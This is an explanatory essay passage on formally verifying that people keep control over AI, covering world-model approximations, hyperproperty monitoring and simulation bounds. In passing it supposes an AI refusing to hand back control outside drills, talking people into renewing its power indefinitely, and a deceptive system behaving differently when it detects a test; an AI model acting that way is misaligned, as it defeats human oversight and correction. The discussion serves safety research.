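In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Verification on this scale would previously have needed years of expert effort. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that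 programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to 239 entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a model of a particular kind of processor running Linux.

An input of that size can have over 500 million bits, so there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs. No program could try them all, but the proofs don't require this, because one argument can cover every input. Similarly, an exhaustive search of the 10¹⁸ states in the society with three copies would take decades, but a good invariant might make a one-page proof possible.

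Particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be proved. No algorithm can decide every statement of arithmetic, yet Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof is 13 million lines long and has 29,500 intermediate theorems. An AI that can do this could plausibly also look for invariants, recovery plans and prophecy variables. People would not have to trust the AI, since a separate program checks the proof. However, the library proofs concern each run by itself, so they are not evidence that proofs with quantifier alternation have become as easy to produce.

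Making proofs easier also doesn't remove the work of writing the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI takes over more of the proving, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this argument, but the library proofs support it. A crash is easy to define, and the project could start from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. The people who wrote those tests had already decided where each one should start and what would count as failure.

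The available tools may also influence what people specify. TLA+, a language for designing software, lets engineers check invariants and conditions on single runs. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that TLA+ cannot directly express that something is possible, such as that a game is winnable, or compare one run with another. Engineers can work around some of these limits by storing a run's history or running two copies of the system. But a team with a deadline may instead prove an invariant that the tool can check and describe the result as a guarantee of human control. The proof would be correct, but it might hold equally well in System C.

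## What the world model must get right, and what one history can show

A proof about human control can be correct for a model and still wrong about the world. Nobody can describe a society exactly, so modellers have to choose whether to allow too many behaviours or too few. The usual advice is to allow too many. That is safe for a claim that nothing bad will happen, but a proof that people can still recover may rely on a recovery that is possible only in the model.

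### Allowing too much

Programmers often start with a loose specification and rule out behaviours in stages until a computer can run what is left, a method called stepwise refinement. Each stage only removes traces, so any trace property that holds for the specification also holds for the final program.

Clarkson and Schneider show how refinement can break a hyperproperty. A system stores a secret bit and may output 0, 1 or the secret. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A programmer then refines the system by removing choices until it always outputs the secret. Every run of the new system was already possible in the old one, yet the new system leaks the secret every time.

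The hyperproperties that always survive refinement are those that, when they hold for a set of traces, also hold for every subset of it. They include all trace properties and many comparisons over all runs, such as the rule that any two runs have the same plans for as long as they have the same votes. A requirement that another run exists usually does not survive refinement. For example, generalized noninterference may hold only because a third run combines the votes of one run with the plans of another, so it fails if a programmer deletes the third run.

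The world relates to its model much as a finished program relates to a loose specification. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximates those effects. In an overapproximation, everything that can happen in the world has a counterpart in the model, but the model may also contain events that cannot happen. If *W* is the set of the world's traces and *M* the set of the model's, then

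*W* ⊆ *M*.

A proof that no trace in *M* is bad therefore also covers *W*, and so does a proof that any two traces in *M* with equal votes have equal plans. But a loose model can produce false alarms. If it lets the plan change for unspecified reasons, it will fail the comparison of traces even if the real system would pass. A model that allows every trace is always sound, but it can't be used to prove anything of interest.

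### A way back that exists only in the model

Suppose a city's power grid passes through three states. In Manual, engineers run the grid. In Recent, the first years after an AI starts running it, the engineers still work there and could take over again. In Established, the AI still runs the grid, but the engineers have retired and nobody else has learned the job.

A modeller who does not track staffing merges Recent and Established into one state, Automated. To allow everything that can happen, the model must let Automated lead to Manual, because Recent can lead to Manual.

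| Description | Possible steps once the AI runs the grid | Way back to Manual |
|---|---|---|
| The city | Recent to Manual, Recent or Established; Established only to itself | From Recent only |
| Model with every step that some merged state can take | Automated to Manual or Automated | Always |
| Model with only the steps that every merged state can take | Automated only to itself | Never |

The model in the second row is a sound overapproximation. If a verifier proves that the AI never cuts off the hospital in this model, the AI never does so in the city either. But the verifier can also prove that a way back to manual control always exists in the model, which is false in the city once the engineers have retired. Each step of that proof is correct, but this model can't support claims about what remains possible in the city.

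Such a claim needs an underapproximation, which may leave out real possibilities but must not add any. The one in the third row is too pessimistic about the early years, but any way back in an underapproximation also exists in the city. To give the right answer for both periods, a model has to record whether the engineers are still there.

To verify that a way back always exists, the checker has to overestimate the set of states the city may reach and underestimate the set of steps that lead back. If people must be able to recover no matter what the AI does, the model should also underestimate people's options and overestimate the range of the AI's responses.

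Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, prove the corresponding rule for formulas that compare runs. In a proof, a substitute set of runs may stand in for the system's own runs after "for every run" only if it omits none of them. After "there is a run", it may do so only if it adds none. The influence formulas begin "for every run there is a run", so they need one set of each kind. Suppose

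*M*⁻ ⊆ *W* ⊆ *M*⁺.

If every run in *M*⁺ has a suitable partner in *M*⁻, then every run in *W* has a suitable partner in *W*. A single model can serve as both *M*⁺ and *M*⁻ only if it is exact about the facts in the formula.

This complicates the advice to list every way people might behave and have the verifier check them all. A longer list is more cautious when the aim is to prove that the AI causes no harm whatever people do. But if the specification counts the listed behaviours as ways for people to regain control, a longer list can be reckless. For example, it might include ten million workers going on strike on the same morning, which perhaps nobody could organise. A specification of control therefore needs a long list of what people might do and a shorter list of what they are able to do.

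The best evidence for the shorter list is a demonstration. If the engineers run the grid by hand for one weekend each year, they show that they could take back control that weekend. This is weaker evidence that they could do so the following year, when two of them may retire, or in a real dispute, when the AI might not give up control as it does in drills.

### One error in a thousand steps

A model may also fail to be an overapproximation, because something happens that it does not allow. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this case. Suppose a policy provably meets a specification for *n* steps in the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the world with a probability of at least

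(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is about 37 percent. It is a lower limit, not a forecast, because many errors in the model would do no harm.

The formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. We can then multiply the chances of being right at each step, whether or not the errors are independent. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the bound falls to 1 − *n*ε. When ε = 1/*n*, this bound is zero, because every possible history could contain exactly one error, at a step that varies between histories. At the other extreme, someone may think the model has a 5 percent chance of being wrong from the start and no chance of going wrong later. The model then has a 95 percent chance of being right throughout, however long the run.

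The length of a step matters a great deal. A thousand daily steps cover less than three years, while 50 years contain about 18,250. With ε still at 0.001, the bound for 50 years is roughly 1 in 85 million. Raising it to 99 percent would require a daily chance of error below about 1 in 1.8 million.

Comparing two runs doubles the number of steps at which the model can be wrong. If the same limit applies to every step of both, the bound for 1,000 steps falls from 37 to about 14 percent. People may notice that real events have departed from the model, but if the second run never happened, they will never see an error in it.

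When the claim is that a way back exists, searching the model for one makes model error more dangerous. Suppose people have no way back, but a modeller considers 1,000 conceivable exits and wrongly includes each with an independent probability of 0.001. The model then has about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one false exit. Because a single exit is enough to prove the claim, a solver that looks for any way back will find the false one. A short plan that people have rehearsed is much safer, because it relies on fewer steps and nobody chose it by searching the model for something that worked.

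Over an unbounded horizon, the formula gives no guarantee, because (1 − ε)ⁿ approaches zero for any fixed ε above zero. A guarantee that people will always keep control would need a model whose yearly chance of error shrinks fast enough that the chances over all years add up to a small number. Assuming this might be reasonable for a machine that engineers keep testing and improving, but it is hard to justify for a society that AI is changing.

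Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited period, after which it stops or switches to a safe mode unless a verifier approves it again. With daily steps and ε at 0.001, the bound for one year is about 69 percent. Renewing the approval 50 times does not change the bound for the full 50 years unless people use the renewals to find and correct errors.

Renewal can also hide a gradual loss if each year's check starts from the influence people still have, which is the same flaw as in the rule that allows a 1 percent fall every year. A safe mode in which people run things themselves has to remain available, so the yearly check must also include a claim that people can return to it, and that claim requires a cautious model.

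### How much of a society can anyone model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build the models these guarantees need. He argues that a proof will at best cover a simplified picture of the world, and only for short periods. Modellers also need detailed data about the starting conditions, which they often cannot get. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers proved that its software would not fail because of bugs in its own design. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and a guarantee against loss of control would be harder to prove than one about the landing.

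Dickson adds that a correct proof about a machine does not show that the machine in front of us is the one in the proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that guaranteed-safe AI shifts the problem to the world model, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach. It accepts that the guarantees concern a model but replies that the model does not have to be precise. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without specifying the exact temperature. A less precise model also needs less data about the starting conditions, since it can allow for a range of them.

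Dickson thinks that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating a whole human body. The defence's reply is that one could rule out infection by checking whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, which involves only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it errs in the safe direction.

A virus has to enter a cell, but gradual disempowerment seems to have no such bottleneck. People can lose influence through jobs, elections, advice, culture or all of them together. A modeller could still set conservative limits on particular channels, such as a cap on how much money an AI may spend without approval. Those limits would not guarantee human influence as a whole unless they covered every channel.

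According to the defence, short periods are less of a drawback if a reliable backup exists. In the arrangement it describes, a simple controller backs up an advanced one. The verifier checks, a few steps ahead, that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety, and hands over control before that stops being true. It therefore does not have to prove that the advanced controller is safe forever. This works well for an aircraft whose simple controller does not lose its abilities over time. When the backup is a human institution, its abilities may shrink while the AI is in charge, so the verifier needs an up-to-date estimate of what people can still do.

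The defence also names kinds of problem for which guaranteed-safe AI is a poor fit, including systems with chaotic dynamics and outcomes that depend on individual people in ways that do not average out. Supply chains and electrical grids suit it better. A forecast of total working hours might be accurate even if nobody can predict what any one worker will do, but a few people can change the course of a revolt or a close election.

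In a comment on the defence, one reader asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. One answer is to let the modelled people do anything. This model is sound, and it may be enough to prove that an AI returns a power when its term expires, whatever people have come to believe. But in such a model an AI could talk everyone into renewing the power forever, so nobody could use the model to prove that people will keep their influence. Ruling that out would require limits on how far an AI can persuade people, and nobody can yet state such limits with much confidence.

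Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI only needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, while a verifier needs a model that covers everything the AI might do. The reply also does not apply to gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any AI having a plan.

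Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can dispute them. For example, someone who reads the model of the city's grid could point out that it omits the engineers.

In the discussion of Dickson's article, Steve Omohundro argues that developers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. Another commenter accepts that one can prove what a program will do, for instance that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but argues that nobody could prove it will never trigger an unknown fault in another computer on the internet. That proof would need a list of every way the rest of the world can go wrong.

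Both points apply to control. Designers can build a mechanism that returns a power to people after five years and prove that it works, but they cannot redesign the society around it, where an AI could gain influence through a channel that no model includes.

### When there is only one run

The self-driving car with a guarantee also had monitors to check its world model during driving. The guarantee depends on the assumptions these monitors check. One critic of the defence supports such monitoring but overlooks this dependence when saying it would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee.

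What a monitor can establish depends on how many runs it observes. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, distinguish three cases:

- In parallel monitoring, a fixed number of runs arrive side by side.
- In unbounded sequential monitoring, they arrive one after another, and there may always be more.
- In bounded sequential monitoring, they also arrive one after another, but only up to a known number.

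Suppose many cities use the same AI to turn votes into plans, and each city's record counts as one run. A monitor can refute the rule that equal votes lead to equal plans as soon as the records include two cities with equal votes but different plans. It cannot confirm the rule while new records keep arriving, because a later record might violate it.

Quantifier alternation usually makes both verdicts impossible. Suppose every city must have a partner city with the opposite votes and different plans. A city without a partner may get one later, and even if every city has a partner now, a new city may lack one. Finkbeiner and colleagues conclude that almost no formula with alternation can be monitored when the number of runs has no limit, because no finite set of observations is enough to reach a verdict.

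Limiting the number of cities makes a verdict possible by the time the last record is complete, but the verdict covers only the cities on the list. A city may lack a partner merely because no other city on the list voted differently, even though its own voters could have done so and would have got a different plan.

To make comparisons, the monitor also has to store past records. Checking that equal votes lead to equal plans requires keeping the plans that went with every pattern of votes it has seen. Some rules require much less storage. If all cities had to have the same plans whatever their votes, the monitor could keep only the first record and compare every later one with it.

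A whole society runs only once, so the monitor can compare its history only with itself. The votes and plans in that comparison are always identical, so one history can never violate the rule that equal votes lead to equal plans, even if the AI ignores every vote. Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who avoids this problem by resetting the system and watching it run again, but nobody can do that with a whole society.

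An alternative is to treat each year as a separate run, which assumes that nothing relevant carries over from one year to the next. Under that assumption, if people vote for plan 1 in two years and get plan 1 after one vote and plan 0 after the other, the AI seems not to follow the votes. But in a real society, the AI may have had an update, the budget may have shrunk, or a law may have changed between the votes.

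Other societies can serve as a second run, though they never match exactly. Two cities that voted differently usually also differ in wealth, politics and local industry, and any of these could explain why their plans differ. Cities where the vote was almost tied make a better comparison, because a narrow win for either side is closer to chance. But comparing them can show only the effect of the votes they held, not what would have happened if all of them had tried to repeal the AI's authority.

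An experiment gives better control over the comparison because developers can copy an AI, which nobody can do with a society. In a security technique called secure multi-execution, a computer runs several copies of a program with different secret inputs. Developers could likewise give two copies of a planning AI the same records and random numbers but opposite votes. If both copies choose the same plan, the vote made no difference to that choice. This is close to what the influence formula requires, because the AI's policy and the random numbers are the same in both runs.

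The experiment covers only one decision, so to learn what the different plan would have led to over the following decades, developers would also have to simulate how people respond to it. The AI might also behave differently in a test. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about empirical testing in general, noting that a deceptive system could look for features that occur only in tests.

### Constructing the missing runs

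A monitor can also compare the runs observed so far with others that a program constructs from them. Chalupa and colleagues call such a program a generator and treat it as part of the specification.

Their first example is a security rule called initial-state opacity, which requires every run to look, to the public, like some run that began in a non-secret state. A monitor that only observes can never report a violation, since a matching run might still turn up. It can report one if a generator constructs every run that could begin in a non-secret state, even if the generator also includes some impossible runs. If none of these runs matches the observed one, no real run ever will.

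The same method can distinguish voting systems A and C after a century in which every vote and every plan was 1. To do so, the generator takes each system's rules as input and constructs every history they allow. For C, it constructs only the history that happened, so the monitor can report that voters had no alternative. For A, it also constructs histories in which people vote for 0 and get plan 0. Both systems have the same record, so the difference comes entirely from the rules given to the generator.

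The monitor can report that people lacked influence only if its generator omits no history in which their votes would have mattered, and it can certify that they had influence only if the generator adds no impossible history. Plausible accounts of what might have happened, whether written by a historian or a language model, are not enough for either verdict.

Chalupa and colleagues prove that constructed runs need to agree with the corresponding real runs only on what the formula refers to, such as votes and plans. The generator therefore doesn't have to describe a whole society, which makes the method more practical. It still has to determine which votes and plans can occur together, and over several decades that may depend on many things that aren't in the formula.

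Some comparisons avoid this difficulty by using an ideal instead of an alternative history. When several users change the same data at once, programmers often require linearizability, meaning that the results match some order in which the users could have acted one at a time. The generator only has to rearrange operations that the monitor has observed. Similarly, officials recounting votes apply the legal rule to the recorded ballots and compare the result with the plan in force, which requires no model of society. A recount would expose an AI that ignored the votes, but it would reveal no problem in System C, where every ballot matches the plan.

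### What 18,400 simulated runs can show

If the requirement concerns a probability, a simulator can supply many runs. Suppose officials want to estimate the probability *p* that a vote for repeal takes effect within five years. They run a simulator *n* times and calculate the fraction *q* of runs in which it does. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that this fraction is off by *t* or more:

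P(|*q* − *p*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*nt*²).

To estimate *p* to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, we set *t* to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives

*n* = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

The number of runs needed does not depend on how many states the simulator has, which is a great advantage over searching all of them. A simulated society with a trillion states needs no more runs than one with a million, although each run may take longer.

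Measuring influence requires comparing what happens after a vote for repeal with what happens after a vote against. By the same inequality, about 73,800 pairs of runs, or nearly 148,000 runs in all, are enough to estimate the difference to within 0.01. Developers often need fewer if they use the same random numbers in both runs of a pair.

Sampling is much less useful for rare events. An estimate to within 0.01 cannot distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a thousand. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a disaster has a probability below one in a million takes about three million runs without one. No number of samples can prove that the disaster never happens on any run.

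These numbers also measure only the error from using a finite sample. Suppose the simulator of the city's grid leaves out the engineers' retirement and puts the probability of returning to manual control at 95 percent, when the real probability is zero. With 18,400 runs, the estimate will probably be within one percentage point of 95 percent. With a thousand times as many, it will probably be within about 0.03 points of 95 percent, which is still about 95 points too high.

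To learn about the simulator's own error, people have to compare its predictions with events. One history gives little evidence about the accuracy of 50-year predictions, since a forecast of 90 percent is compatible with either outcome. Daily predictions are easier to test. If the simulator has been right on 1,000 days in a row, and its chance of error is the same every day, we can be 95 percent confident that this chance is below about 0.3 percent. At an error rate of 0.3 percent, the lower bound on its chance of being right on all of the next 1,000 days is only about 5 percent.

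The guarantee of 99 percent over 50 years needed the chance of an error each day to be below 1 in 1.8 million. Establishing that from a record of correct predictions would take about 5.4 million days, or 15,000 years, without an error. A thousand cities could supply that many days in 15 years if they were similar enough for one model to fit them all and their errors were independent, but cities that use the same AI might well fail together.

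Such a record would cover only the steps that people and AI systems had taken. A model could correctly predict every day in a thousand cities and still be wrong about what would happen if people tried to take back control, because no city had tried. A few cities could test this by taking back control for a week while the others carried on as usual.
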